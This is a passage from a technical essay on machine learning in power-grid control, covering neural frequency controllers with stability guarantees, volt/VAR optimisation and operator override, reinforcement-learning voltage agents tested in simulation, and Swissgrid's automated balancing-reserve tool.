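| Delayed (Australia) | first 5 minutes | return frequency to 50 Hz |

A Dynamic Containment battery must reach full power within one second, but when inertia is low, frequency can fall a long way in that time. In the example with H = 2, it falls below 49.5 hertz after 0.8 seconds.

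AEMO accepts variable controllers, which follow a droop line, and switching controllers, which turn a block of generation or demand on or off at a set frequency. For low-frequency response on the mainland, AEMO normally chooses a switching frequency between 49.8 and 49.6 hertz. Larger blocks get settings closer to the normal frequency, so they switch first. A unit that AEMO has enabled must respond to its local frequency "without further instruction from AEMO".

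### Where learning can enter

Machine learning could help with this loop without taking it over, for example by tuning the controllers before they enter service. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Inverter Control*, a 2024 paper, used reinforcement learning to choose the two gains of an inverter's current controller, which determine how strongly it reacts to an error. This controller holds the inverter's current at the value set by a frequency-response rule such as droop. On real hardware with fixed gains, the inverter had a small spike and then settled immediately. A second version let a neural network change the gains continuously, but the network would have to run 24,000 times a second and did not yet fit on the microcontroller. With the fixed version, an engineer has two numbers to check, and no learned software runs on the device.

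A second use is to estimate inertia. If a known amount of power disappears and instruments record how fast frequency falls, the formula gives H directly. *Practical Power System Inertia Monitoring Based on Pumped Storage Hydropower Operation Signature* (2024) does this with conventional calculations, after reducing noise in the readings. Neural networks could also estimate inertia between such events, and *Consensus + Innovations Approach for Online Distributed Multi-Area Inertia Estimation* (2024) cites one that Linaro and colleagues published in 2023 for continuous estimation. The estimate doesn't control equipment directly, but grid companies can use it to decide how much response to hold and how to set load shedding. If the estimate is too high, they could hold too little response and might not notice until a plant trips.

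Machine learning could also help to schedule reserves. Australia schedules them with conventional optimisation. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the market's rules, explains in *Improving contingency FCAS arrangements* (2026) that the amount of response needed depends mainly on the largest single loss the grid has to survive, and that the market software finds the cheapest mix of energy and reserves. *Machine Learning-assisted Dynamics-Constrained Day-Ahead Energy Scheduling* (2023) uses machine learning to help produce the following day's schedule, which also has to respect limits on frequency.

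Reinforcement learning can also divide the work among batteries. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on a signal recorded in 2013 from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. The signal had one value every ten seconds, so the task was slower than fast frequency response. The learned controller assigned each request to a battery, and it markedly reduced the deep charging cycles that wear batteries out.

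### A neural network in place of the droop line

The most direct use of machine learning here is to let a neural network decide how much power an inverter injects when the grid's frequency deviates. An inverter can follow almost any curve relating frequency deviation to power, and a straight line is seldom the best one. But a badly shaped curve can make generators swing against each other instead of settling.

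*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) solved this by restricting the shape of the function the network can learn, rather than relying on training to produce a stable controller. Each controller measures only the frequency deviation ω at its own location and returns u(ω), the power to withdraw from the grid. When frequency is low, u is negative and the inverter injects power. The network must meet three conditions: u(0) = 0, u stays within the inverter's limits, and u never decreases as ω rises, which makes the response monotone.

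The proof of stability relies on a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity V that equals zero when the grid is at its balance point and is positive everywhere else nearby. If V always shrinks, the grid has to settle, much as a marble in a bowl comes to rest once friction has used up its energy. Here V resembles the energy of the disturbance. It contains a kinetic part, ½ Σ M(ω − ω*)², where M is a generator's inertia and ω* is the deviation at which the whole grid finally settles. To this the proof adds a part for the angles between generators and a small correction. The controllers contribute to the rate of change of V mainly through

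−Σ (ω − ω*) × (u(ω) − u(ω*))

If u never decreases, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative. The minus sign then means the controllers can only help V shrink. Together with the grid's natural damping, this gives dV/dt ≤ −cV for some positive c, so V decays at least exponentially.

The network has to keep this shape throughout training. For positive deviations, it adds up terms of the form q × max(ω − d, 0), each starting at a larger deviation d than the one before. The slope at any point is the sum of the weights q of the terms that have started, and the construction keeps every such sum at zero or above. For example, the network can represent weights of 4 and −3, which give slopes of 4 and then 1, but it cannot represent weights of 4 and −5, because the second slope would be −1. A mirrored set of terms covers negative deviations. Training produces a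 droop line with several bends.

The guarantee does not depend on the exact inertia of the generators or the layout of the lines, which is an advantage on a grid where both change. But it assumes a simplified model in which voltages stay constant, lines lose no energy, the angles between connected points stay below 90 degrees, and each controller responds instantly to its local frequency. The proof also shows only that the grid will settle, not how low frequency might go first. Frequency could fall below 48.8 hertz and customers could be disconnected before the grid stabilizes.

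Cui and colleagues tested the design in simulation, on a standard model of the New England grid with 10 generators and 39 connection points. They used more detailed generator models than the proof assumes and included the circuits that measure frequency. They also trained a neural network without the restrictions. Its score converged during training, as the restricted network's did, but in use it produced large and growing oscillations. Training covers only a limited number of disturbances, so a good score does not show that a controller is stable.

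The restricted network scored about 11 percent better than the best straight droop line on a measure combining the largest frequency deviation with the control effort. When the researchers simulated a sudden rise in demand, the deviation was about the same as with ordinary droop, but the inverters used less power. On this evidence, a learned curve would reduce control effort more than it would improve grid safety.

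Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Srivastava, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and Cortés (2022), in *Learning Invariant Stabilizing Controllers for Frequency Regulation under Variable Inertia*, trained a linear controller to imitate optimal solutions for different levels of inertia. They proved that it stabilises their model as inertia switches between levels, even when the current level is unknown, and illustrated it on a simulated grid with 12 connection points. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) aims to keep frequency both stable and within set bounds. It uses deep networks as controllers in the wind turbines of a small grid that also has diesel generators. The paper describes these controllers as deployed, but on a modified standard test system with 33 nodes rather than a live grid.

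### What is in service, and who approves it

Almost all fast frequency response in service today uses conventional control. Britain prescribes the curve that relates a unit's power output to grid frequency, and Australia asks for either a proportional response or a switch at a fixed frequency. No public account seems to describe a learned controller providing fast frequency response on a live grid. Manufacturers do not usually publish their inverter software, so there may have been an unreported trial.

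British payment rules also discourage battery owners from using a neural network to improve on the official response curve, because they would lose money by departing from it. Batteries in the Dynamic Containment service report their performance 20 times a second. Payment starts to fall when output strays outside the permitted range by more than 3 percent for a fifth of a second, and it can fall to zero above 7 percent.

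People are out of the loop during the event, so they supervise by approving designs, settings and tests. The energy regulator Ofgem approves the terms of the British services, most recently in *Decision to approve Dynamic Response Services proposed amendments* (2026). Before a battery can take part, it has to pass tests of how long it can sustain its output, how it follows a sweep of frequencies, how it reacts to a sudden step, and how it behaves on the live grid. An engineer appointed by the provider signs off the results. NESO can later instruct a unit to disarm, but that is far too slow to correct a bad response in its first second.

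These tests would suit some learned controllers better than others. The controller that Cui and colleagues designed has one input and stays fixed after training. A frequency sweep would trace its whole curve, and an engineer could check that curve against the design as easily as with ordinary droop. A controller that used many inputs, or kept changing its own settings, could pass the same sweep and still behave differently in untested conditions. Hornsea's conventional controllers had a similar problem, since their fault appeared when the wind farm's electrical network was unusually weak.

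People also decide how much response to buy. In June 2026 NESO found that unexpected swings in power were increasingly pushing frequency outside its operating range of 49.8 to 50.2 hertz. From 17 June it bought about 200 to 400 megawatts more Dynamic Containment while it was still investigating the root cause.

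## Closed-loop voltage and reactive power control

Voltage control on distribution feeders is often slower than fast frequency response, which has to act before anyone could approve it. Software recalculates transformer and capacitor settings every few minutes or every hour, so a grid company can usually choose whether an operator approves each change or the software makes it alone. Some companies already let conventional software act without approval. Researchers have trained machine-learning controllers for the same task, but almost all of their published tests ran on simulated grids.

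### How solar power raises voltage

The approximate voltage drop (RP + XQ)/V comes from a longer equation. For a line from point i to point j, Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, give it as

Vj² = Vi² − 2(RP + XQ) + (R² + X²)I²

where I is the current, and P and Q are the real and reactive power flowing from i towards j. The last term is small on most feeders. Without it, Vi² − Vj² equals 2(RP + XQ). The left side is the same as (Vi − Vj)(Vi + Vj), and because the two voltages differ by only a few percent, their sum is close to 2V. Dividing both sides by 2V leaves the drop, (RP + XQ)/V.

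Suppose a 12-kilovolt feeder has a resistance of 2 ohms and a reactance of 3 ohms, with a solar farm at the far end. At noon the farm exports 3 megawatts, so P is −3 million watts. With no reactive power, the voltage drop is 2 × (−3,000,000) / 12,000, or −500 volts, which means the voltage rises by about 4.2 percent. If meters near the substation read 122 volts, meters near the farm read about 127, above the limit of 126.

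The farm's inverter can absorb reactive power while it exports. If it absorbs 1 megavar (a million VAR), Q becomes +1 million, and the second term adds a voltage drop of 3 × 1,000,000 / 12,000 = 250 volts. That halves the rise, and the meters near the farm read about 124.5 volts. The line then carries about 5 percent more current and produces about 11 percent more heat, because losses grow with the square of the current.

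Absorbing reactive power is less effective where resistance exceeds reactance, as it does in many low-voltage cables. With R = 3 and X = 1, the same megavar would cancel only a ninth of the voltage rise, and the company would have to lower the voltage at the transformer or ask the farm to export less.

Many inverters can follow a volt/VAR curve, which sets how much reactive power they absorb or supply at each voltage. Most large Spanish renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power to voltage in this way during the April 2025 blackout, because they ran at a fixed power factor.

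### What volt/VAR optimisation does

A feeder usually has several devices that affect its voltage. The substation transformer has a tap changer, which alters its ratio in small steps, and regulators further along the line do the same. Capacitor banks switch on and off, and inverters can vary their reactive power smoothly. If each device follows only its local settings, they may work against each other. Volt/VAR optimisation chooses their settings together.

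The software minimises a quantity such as losses or demand, but it has to keep the voltage within limits at every point and the current within the rating of every line. It should also avoid needless switching. The number of possible settings grows quickly with the number of devices. Forty capacitors that can each be on or off allow more than a trillion combinations, before counting the transformer taps.

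The grid company has to choose the objective, because some aims conflict. *Volt-VAR* (Weikert, 2024), an article for American electricity cooperatives, gives the example of a factory at the end of a 10-mile feeder that draws 200 amperes, partly to magnetise its motors. When a capacitor bank next to the factory supplies some of that reactive power, the current falls to 175 amperes, the voltage drop shrinks from 13.2 to 10.4 percent and losses fall from 238 to 181 kilowatts. But the power leaving the substation rises from 2.00 to 2.06 megawatts, presumably because the factory's equipment draws more at the higher voltage.

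Conservation voltage reduction uses the same effect in reverse. The company runs a feeder near the bottom of the permitted voltage range, where many appliances draw less power. Engineers measure the benefit by the CVR factor, the percentage fall in demand or energy for each 1 percent fall in voltage. Weikert gives a range of 0.3 to 1.0, and sometimes higher. On a feeder that delivers 20,000 megawatt-hours a year, lowering the voltage by 3 percent would save 180 megawatt-hours at a factor of 0.3 and 600 at a factor of 1. Heaters with thermostats draw less power at a lower voltage but run for longer, so lowering their voltage reduces the evening peak more than the year's energy use.

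### Advice, automatic operation and override

Companies can automate this work in stages. Weikert starts with capacitors and regulators that follow their own local settings. A company can then let operators change those settings remotely, for example before an evening peak. Central software can adjust the regulators once it has voltage readings from customers' smart meters, and it can also switch the capacitors if it has communication links to them. A capacitor control that measures its own voltage and switches without approval is already a small closed loop, although Weikert calls local control "open-loop" because no reading from the end of the line reaches a central computer.

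Oracle's *Using Optimization in Real-Time Mode*, part of the manual for a control-room product, shows how similar advice and automatic control can be. The same optimiser runs in both modes. It uses predicted loads for the next few hours, typically four to six, and runs hourly or at the end of each shorter load-calculation cycle. In manual mode it recommends changes if the benefit is significant, and an operator has to open the recommendation, turn it into a switching plan and carry it out. In automatic mode the software carries out the plan itself and adds an entry to the operator's work list.

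In automatic mode, the software still hands a plan back to the operator if the plan would leave worse voltage or loading violations than the grid already has, if a proposed voltage setting breaks a configured limit, or if the sensor readings look suspect. It also caps extreme settings, so if the optimiser proposes 108 percent of nominal voltage and the limit is 105, the plan contains 105. An administrator can set the software to go ahead despite suspect readings or a breached limit, so two companies with the same product may have very different levels of supervision.

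The operator can override the software in several ways:

- abort a plan while the software is calculating it or carrying it out
- disable a single feeder, whose devices then go back to their normal settings in the next cycle
- return the devices on every participating feeder to their normal settings, for example before a storm

Operators who watch the work list are on the loop. If they are busy with a fault elsewhere, an automatic plan may finish before they open it, although they can still reverse most of its effects. The handover to an operator also depends on the software detecting that something is wrong. The optimiser and its check on violations use the same model of the network, so an error in that model, such as a capacitor recorded on the wrong feeder, could cause both to give wrong results.

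Local controllers can limit the damage if the central software fails. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2018) describes a voltage-control project called DSDR in which the central optimiser sends each regulator only a target voltage. The regulator holds that target between the optimiser's runs, so it can respond to a sudden change without waiting for the next calculation. The software also checks that each setting has changed and can retry if it has not. The engineers worried that these checks would slow the system down and had to test and tune it extensively.

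### Measured savings

ComEd, the utility for Chicago and northern Illinois, began a voltage optimisation programme in 2018. The company reported savings of about 100,000 megawatt-hours in 2024 and more than 1 million since the start. T&D World's *ComEd’s VO Program Saves Over 65 GWh of Energy* reports another 65,286 megawatt-hours saved, apparently for 2025. That was 6 percent above the company's goal and enough to power 8,900 homes for a year.

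These savings figures are estimates, because nobody can meter what customers would have used at the higher voltage. ComEd worked with outside evaluators and regulators to develop a CVR factor for its whole grid, according to T&D World's *ComEd Leverages Voltage Optimization for Energy Savings*. The average factor came from a regression on almost 200 feeders. This is much better evidence than a simulation, though it supports the total savings more strongly than the savings on any one feeder. The figures also don't show how often operators intervene.

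In Britain, the distribution company Electricity North West (2018) tried a similar scheme, Smart Street, for two years from January 2016. It installed equipment in its main control room, at 6 primary substations and at 38 smaller ones, which served about 67,000 customers. According to the company's overview of the trial, a single optimiser handled voltage violations, losses and demand, and could also join low-voltage circuits into loops. The company normally kept these circuits separate so that a fault would cut off fewer customers. Electricity North West (2019) later asked for £15.09 million to extend the scheme to 180 substations.

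Any learned controller therefore has to be judged against the conventional systems that already work on live feeders. An improvement over a feeder with no coordinated control would not show that learning adds anything.

### When the controller reacts too strongly

A closed loop can fail even if every sensor is accurate and every device carries out its commands correctly. Suppose an inverter measures the voltage, uses its curve to calculate how much reactive power to absorb, and moves straight to that amount. The voltage falls, so at the next step the inverter absorbs less, and the voltage rises again. These swings die out or grow depending on how strongly the inverter reacts.

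Engineers often express voltage and power as fractions of a reference value, known as per unit. Let k be the inverter's reaction and X the sensitivity of the line. With k = 10, a voltage 1 percent too high makes the inverter absorb a tenth of the reference power. With X = 0.05, absorbing the full reference power lowers the voltage by 5 percent. If the voltage would be d above target without any help, and is e above target now, then at the next step

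e(next) = d − kX × e(now)

*Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2015) gives essentially this rule for the inverter and notes that it is prone to instability. The balance point is e = d/(1 + kX). Each step multiplies the distance from that point by −kX, so the loop settles only if kX is below 1.

The swings halve at each step when k = 10 (kX = 0.5) and grow by a quarter when k = 25 (kX = 1.25). The table shows the voltage error in percent when solar export would otherwise hold the voltage 4 percent too high. In the last column, the inverter moves only halfway to its new setting at each step.

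| Step | k = 10, full steps | k = 25, full steps | k = 25, half steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 5.25 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 2.50 | −2.56 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 7.20 | 1.78 |
| Eventually | 2.67 | no balance | 1.78 |

On a real feeder, the swings stop growing when the inverter reaches its limits, but the voltage can then keep jumping between two levels. The last row shows why a high k is tempting, since a stronger reaction would bring the voltage closer to its target if the loop could settle.

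Smaller steps solve this. If the inverter moves a fraction ε of the way each time, the multiplier becomes 1 − ε(1 + kX). For a whole network, *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation* (2022) requires ε to be below both 1 and 2/(1 + kX), where k is now the steepest slope of any curve and X is the size of the sensitivity matrix. For k = 25, any ε below about 0.89 works. *Pseudo-gradient Based Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks* (2015) also found that gradual updates place looser conditions on the curve. However, according to *Learning Local Volt/Var Controllers Towards Efficient Network Operation with Stability Guarantees* (2022), full steps were the current practice and the approach of the IEEE 1547 standard for inverters.

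More inverters make the problem worse, because each one also responds to the voltage changes its neighbours cause. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) derives a safe limit for each inverter's slope, equal to 1 divided by the sum of the relevant sensitivities. An inverter alone on a line with a sensitivity of 0.05 could use a slope of up to 20. With ten neighbours that each contribute 0.03, the sum rises to 0.35 and the limit falls below 3. A slope chosen when three houses had solar panels may therefore be too steep once thirty do. The sensitivities also change with the state of the grid, and giving every inverter the same slope risks instability. Staying under the limit is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so some loops with steeper slopes will still settle.

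Conventional tap changers avoid such swings with a deadband and with staggered delays, so that the device nearest the problem moves first.

An operator who approved each step of an unstable loop could easily miss the fault. When the voltage is too high, the software recommends absorbing reactive power, and when the voltage is then too low, it recommends supplying it. Each recommendation looks right because the fault only becomes visible over several steps, and inverters can take those steps faster than a control room receives readings. An engineer can prevent the fault by checking the slope before the inverter enters service.

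The two papers from 2022 apply this check to learned controllers. They fit each inverter's curve to data but require it to meet conditions that guarantee the loop will settle. Cui and colleagues did something similar for frequency control by making their network's response monotone.

### Learning voltage control by trial and error

Most research on learned voltage control gives a single program a much wider view than one inverter has. The program, or agent, receives measurements from the whole area and sets several devices at once. Training it by reinforcement learning requires a precise description of the task:

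- The state is what the agent can observe, such as voltages and power flows.
- The action is what it can change, such as generator voltage targets, capacitors or transformer taps.
- The reward is a number that rates the result, high if all voltages are within limits and low if they are not.

For each training case, a simulator generates a random pattern of demand and calculates the voltages. The agent picks an action, and the simulator recalculates the voltages and returns a reward. If violations remain, the agent tries again, up to a set number of times. At first its choices are random. After thousands of cases, it has learned which actions tend to bring a high reward in which states.

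One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward for each action a in each state s. After every attempt it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, α sets the size of the correction, and γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. If the estimate was 20, α is 0.1, and the action fixed everything and earned 100, the new estimate is 20 + 0.1 × (100 − 20), or 28. A real grid has too many states for a table of such estimates, so a neural network learns to predict them.

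### Grid Mind and the Jiangsu control centre

Grid Mind was an early and influential version of this idea. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested it on a standard grid model with 14 connection points and 5 generators. State Grid, China's largest grid company, funded the work. The agent observed voltages and power flows and chose a voltage target for each generator, from 95 to 105 percent of nominal in steps of 2.5 percentage points. It had to keep every voltage on the grid within that same range. Its score for each case was the average reward over its attempts, so it scored highest when it solved the problem on the first attempt.

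The agent needed two moves in the eighth training case, but by case 5,000 it corrected six violations in a single move. After several hundred practice cases, it could also handle an outage on any of four lines. In a final test on 10,000 new cases, its score dropped suddenly at around case 4,100 because the program still had a tiny probability of trying a random action and did so there. Random actions are harmless in a simulator, but a grid company would have to switch off this exploration before connecting an agent to equipment.

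The task was also small. The agent had 120 possible actions, one for each way to assign five different targets to five generators (Shi and Wang, *Grid Mind*, slides, June 2019). Letting generators share a target would have given 3,125 combinations, and the developers found that performance deteriorated as the number of actions grew. They also tried a method that chooses targets from a continuous range, which avoids listing every combination.

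At that stage, Grid Mind displayed a suggested action and its expected result, and a human operator was to verify the action before anyone carried it out. Shi and Wang wanted it to become an assistant for operators in the medium term and the core of a "robot" that runs the grid in the long term.

Some of the same researchers then built a prototype for a real control centre, which Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*. They installed it at the Jiangsu Electric Power Company in eastern China in November 2019. Every five minutes it received a snapshot of the grid around Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, 5 power plants and about 100 lines, and calculated new voltage targets for the plants in under 20 milliseconds. Besides keeping voltages and line flows within limits, it was meant to cut transmission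 losses by at least 0.5 percent.

The researchers collected 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020. They report that the agent produced valid controls for 99.41 percent of cases and reduced losses by an average of 3.6 percent. Of the 1,019 snapshots with voltage violations, the agent eliminated the violations in 1,014 and reduced them in the other 5.

To produce these figures, the agent proposed targets for each snapshot, and power-flow software calculated what would have happened. The researchers describe the results as numerical simulations on a real grid in a real-time environment. They do not report that the prototype sent commands to the power plants or that operators carried out its proposals. A pilot project to close the loop by switching capacitors and reactors in one small zone was still "underway". The results therefore show that a learned controller could keep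 up with live data, but not that the prototype controlled any part of the Jiangsu grid.

The test results may also overstate how well the model handles new snapshots. The researchers made extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them and set aside 20 percent for testing. If the copies were exact, most test snapshots would also have appeared in the training set, and a good score would partly reflect memorization.

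Speed alone would not have been a reason to remove the operator from this loop. The calculation took 20 milliseconds, but the agent chose only one target for each of five plants every five minutes, and an operator could check five numbers in that time.

### The New England tests

Engineers at ISO New England, which runs the transmission grid in six north-eastern American states, worked with university researchers to examine the doubts that operators tend to have about such agents. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. All of the tests ran on computer models, despite the paper's title.

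An agent may work less well if the simulator it trained on was wrong. To test this, the researchers trained agents on models with deliberate errors in the lines' electrical properties and tested them on the correct models. The errors ranged from 8 percent on one line to random errors of up to 20 percent either way on every line. The agents still corrected voltages well, usually in one move, but were somewhat worse at minimising power losses. These tests used the 14-point model and an artificial grid with 200 connection points. They did not cover other errors that control rooms face, such as missing readings or wrongly recorded switch positions.

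Operators also want to know how an agent responds to an outage it was not trained on. To test this, the researchers used ISO New England's own grid model, simplified from about 21,000 connection points to 1,200. They trained an agent on 20 outages of one or two elements and tested it on 10 new ones, in 5,000 scenarios. It removed every voltage violation with a single action. This is the most encouraging result in the study, because an agent that had only memorised the 20 training outages would probably have failed. But the researchers chose the ten test outages, which are a small sample of those possible on a grid with thousands of lines and transformers.

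The last doubt is about wear on the transformers. On the 200-point model, one agent that controlled 17 transformers moved all of them in 2,605 of 10,000 tests and 16 of them in almost all the other tests. A human operator would be unlikely to move so many to correct a few voltages. The researchers then added a bonus, ε, to the agent's reward for each transformer it left alone. At ε = 3, the same kind of agent never moved more than 11 transformers and often moved 5 or 6.

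The bonus needs careful setting. Let the agent earn Rp for removing all violations and lose Rn if any remain. Moving m transformers to fix the problem then beats doing nothing only if

Rp + Rn > ε × m

If ε is too large, the agent gets more reward by leaving the voltage outside its limits. Results also varied between agents. With ε = 3, a second agent never moved fewer than 9 transformers and usually moved 11. Agents with the same reward function may behave differently, so an operator would need test results for the particular agent that will control the equipment.

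The study makes a good case that learned voltage control can work despite moderate errors in its model. But it compared learning methods only with each other, not with a conventional optimiser, so it doesn't show whether a company that already has an optimiser would gain anything by replacing it.

### Results from 2026

When researchers do compare a learned controller with a conventional one, the learned controller's advantage can be small. Wang, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation*, trained an agent to support voltage with the batteries of parked electric vehicles. On a simulated feeder with 34 connection points, the agent performed about as well as an ordinary droop controller in normal conditions. Under heavy overload, its voltage recovery came within 10 percent of the droop controller's. Its advantage was that it kept more charge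 in the batteries and more vehicles available to their drivers.

Akter and Nazaripouya tried to make training safer, using a simulated feeder with 13 connection points, solar panels, capacitors and batteries. Before each of the agent's actions takes effect, a separate simulation predicts the resulting voltages. If any would leave the range of 95 to 105 percent of nominal, a "human-guidance" module corrects the action. The module tries the nearest capacitor both on and off and keeps the better setting. If a violation remains, it changes a battery's reactive power by the voltage error divided by the battery's measured effect on voltage, then does the same with real power.

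The agent learns from both versions. The rejected action gets a lower reward than the corrected one, and a further term in the training pulls the agent's choices towards the corrections. The method also adjusts the penalty for violations as training proceeds. The penalty weight λ follows

λ ← λ + η × (average violation − permitted violation)

where η sets the speed of adjustment. Persistent violations raise the weight, so an engineer does not have to guess the right penalty in advance.

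For the final test, the researchers switched the corrections off and ran the agent through 50 simulated days of 24 decisions each. No voltage left the permitted range. Four other learned controllers had violations in between 0.36 and 2.8 percent of voltage readings, and all four had higher losses. The agent's margin was thin, however, with a largest deviation from nominal voltage of 4.89 percent against a limit of 5. The test also doesn't prove that violations are very rare, because even if all 1,200 decisions were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 400.

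The guidance came entirely from the module, a set of rules that imitates an operator with a perfect simulator and unlimited patience. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a sensible correction rule, but it provides no evidence about how real operators would teach or supervise a controller. Real operators would disagree with each other, get tired, and struggle to review the thousands of actions that training requires. The same preview could instead check commands while the controller is running, as a safety filter does.

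### What nobody has shown on a live grid

China has taken learned control further than the voltage studies show. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning pilot in Xinchang County. On 12 June 2026, as solar output surged, the agent issued commands to stop hydropower units and automatically changed the operation of five distribution lines, which ended a reverse flow of power.

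If the state news agency's short article is accurate, a learned controller has acted on a live distribution grid, but it managed power flows rather than voltage and reactive power. The article gives no voltage measurements and does not specify whether an operator could have vetoed the commands. It reports that local use of renewable power rose by about 32 percent in a year, but sunnier weather or additional solar panels could explain some of the increase.

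No public account seems to give measured results from a learned volt/VAR controller that ran a live feeder for months without approval of each action. Such a trial would have to include faulty meters, lost communications and network changes missing from the model. It would also need a fair comparison. Weikert explains that utilities already evaluate voltage reduction by comparing similar days or similar feeders. A utility could likewise alternate a learned controller with its existing optimiser and compare violations, losses, tap changes and how often operators had to step in.

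## Automatic balancing in Switzerland and congestion control in France

Two European transmission companies run closed-loop control on live grids, on timescales of seconds to minutes. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, lets software with machine-learning components order reserve power when it predicts an imbalance between supply and demand. RTE, its French counterpart, lets a model-based controller reduce the output of wind and solar farms when regional lines overload.

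### Balancing energy and the choice between reserves

Swiss electricity suppliers and traders work through balance groups, which are accounts with a schedule of planned production and consumption. Actual production or consumption differs from the schedule when clouds arrive or a plant trips. Swissgrid makes up the difference with balancing energy. It owns no plants for this purpose, so it pays other companies, mainly owners of storage hydropower, to raise or lower their output.

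Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Schweiz* describes three reserves that take over from one another after a power plant fails. The English edition gives the reserves' technical requirements.

| Reserve | What starts it | Full power |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | the plant's own frequency measurement | within 30 seconds |
| Secondary | an automatic signal from Swissgrid, sent every second | within 5 minutes |
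| Tertiary | an order from Swissgrid, at least 2.5 minutes before the plant starts to change its output | 10 minutes after the change starts |

Secondary reserve corrects the current imbalance. Tertiary reserve needs at least 12.5 minutes to reach full power and delivers in 15-minute blocks, so somebody has to forecast the imbalance before ordering the reserve. Tertiary reserve is usually cheaper, and ordering it early keeps secondary reserve free for critical situations. Solar power makes the choice between the two more important, because solar forecast errors tend to stay in the same direction long enough for a slow reserve to correct them.

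Suppose the control room expects a shortage of 200 megawatts over the next 15 minutes, or 50 megawatt-hours. Covering it would cost 5,000 euros with tertiary reserve at 100 euros per megawatt-hour, or 12,500 euros with secondary reserve at 250. But if Swissgrid buys tertiary reserve and then the clouds clear and the shortage never comes, secondary reserve has to take the extra 50 megawatt-hours off the grid.

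Let pT be the price of tertiary energy, pS the price of secondary energy, and pN the amount Swissgrid gets back per megawatt-hour when secondary plants reduce their output. If q is the probability that the shortage is large enough to need one more megawatt-hour, ordering it in advance pays when

q × pS + (1 − q) × pN > pT

If the prices are 100 and 250 euros and Swissgrid gets nothing back for surplus energy, q has to exceed 0.4. On a sunny day, few hydropower plants are running and able to reduce their output, so Swissgrid may have to pay for the reduction. If it pays 200 euros, pN is −200 and q has to exceed 0.67. A good decision therefore requires forecasts of both prices and the imbalance. The real choice is more complicated than this formula because bids come in blocks at many different prices.

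### What the Optimizer Autopilot does

Swissgrid's tool, the Optimizer Autopilot, makes both forecasts, works out which reserve is cheaper and sends the orders for tertiary energy. Swissgrid's *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement, describes a combination of machine-learning models and optimisation problems. This probably means that machine learning produces the forecasts and conventional optimisation selects the reserve, although Swissgrid has not published the design.

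Forecasting the imbalance is the hard part, because the imbalance is what remains after every balance group has made its own best forecast, so most of the easily predictable part is gone. It helps that solar errors persist, since a shortage at 11:00 makes a shortage at 11:15 more likely.

Secondary reserve runs on its own signal, whatever the Optimizer orders. If the Optimizer orders 150 megawatts and the grid turns out to need 200, secondary reserve supplies the other 50. A moderate error therefore costs money but does not immediately threaten the frequency. A large error in the wrong direction could be more serious, because secondary reserve can run out. In the summer of 2024, before the autopilot, imbalances repeatedly used up all available secondary bids.

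Delivery is in 15-minute blocks, so a new decision is due about four times an hour. An operator can issue orders at that rate, so speed did not force Swissgrid to close this loop. Swissgrid's project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, justifies automation by workload and cost. According to the page, specialists have hardly any time for analysis on a busy day, and the complexity exceeds what a person can analyse in real time, so they cannot consistently choose the cheapest option. The difficulty is the amount of thought each decision needs, rather than the number of decisions, as it was with the 200 feeders in the earlier example. A poor choice is also likely to cost most in the busiest hours.

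### From little-used advice to autopilot

The project grew out of several master's theses, according to a Swissgrid blog article. An internal data platform then made it possible to build a prototype, which the company put into the control room as an advisory system. The roadmap dates the deployment to May 2024.

The operators were sceptical. They had activated balancing energy for decades, and asked "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" They hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time. In response, Swissgrid held open discussions about what was going wrong and brought a team of interns into the control centre to help. The interns raised the usage rate until the automatic version was ready.

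At a joint meeting, the teams decided to try automatic operation. Management was paying attention by then, and the project's stated goal was to maximize the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the team turned the recommendations into automatic orders. Autopilot mode started in April according to the roadmap, or in May according to the job advertisement.

Use of the tool rose when interns had time to run it, which suggests that effort was a large part of the problem. If the operators had rejected the tool only because they distrusted its recommendations, the interns' help would not obviously have made a difference. Even good advice does not help a busy operator if it takes longer to process than an ordinary decision, and automatic operation removed that effort.

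A high usage rate does not show that the tool made better decisions than the operators, though. During the advisory year, Swissgrid could have recorded the tool's recommendation and the operator's order for each quarter-hour and compared their costs. It may have done so, since its *Annual Report 2025* mentions a clear added value in the concept phase, but no such comparison seems to be public.

The job advertisement calls Swissgrid the first European transmission company to run such a system, but that depends on how the system is defined. A March 2025 overview by the Swedish grid company Svenska kraftnät (2025) lists automatic activation of its "manual" reserve based on forecast imbalances in each price zone. The overview does not mention machine learning or a comparable choice between reserves, so Swissgrid may still be the first to combine these with automatic activation.

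### The savings, and what Swissgrid has not published

Swissgrid (2026) estimates that the tool saved about 20 million euros in 2025. The company spent 177.3 million francs on balancing energy that year, so the tool would have cut the bill by roughly a tenth. The figure depends on an estimate of what the operators would have ordered without the tool, and Swissgrid does not explain how it made that estimate.

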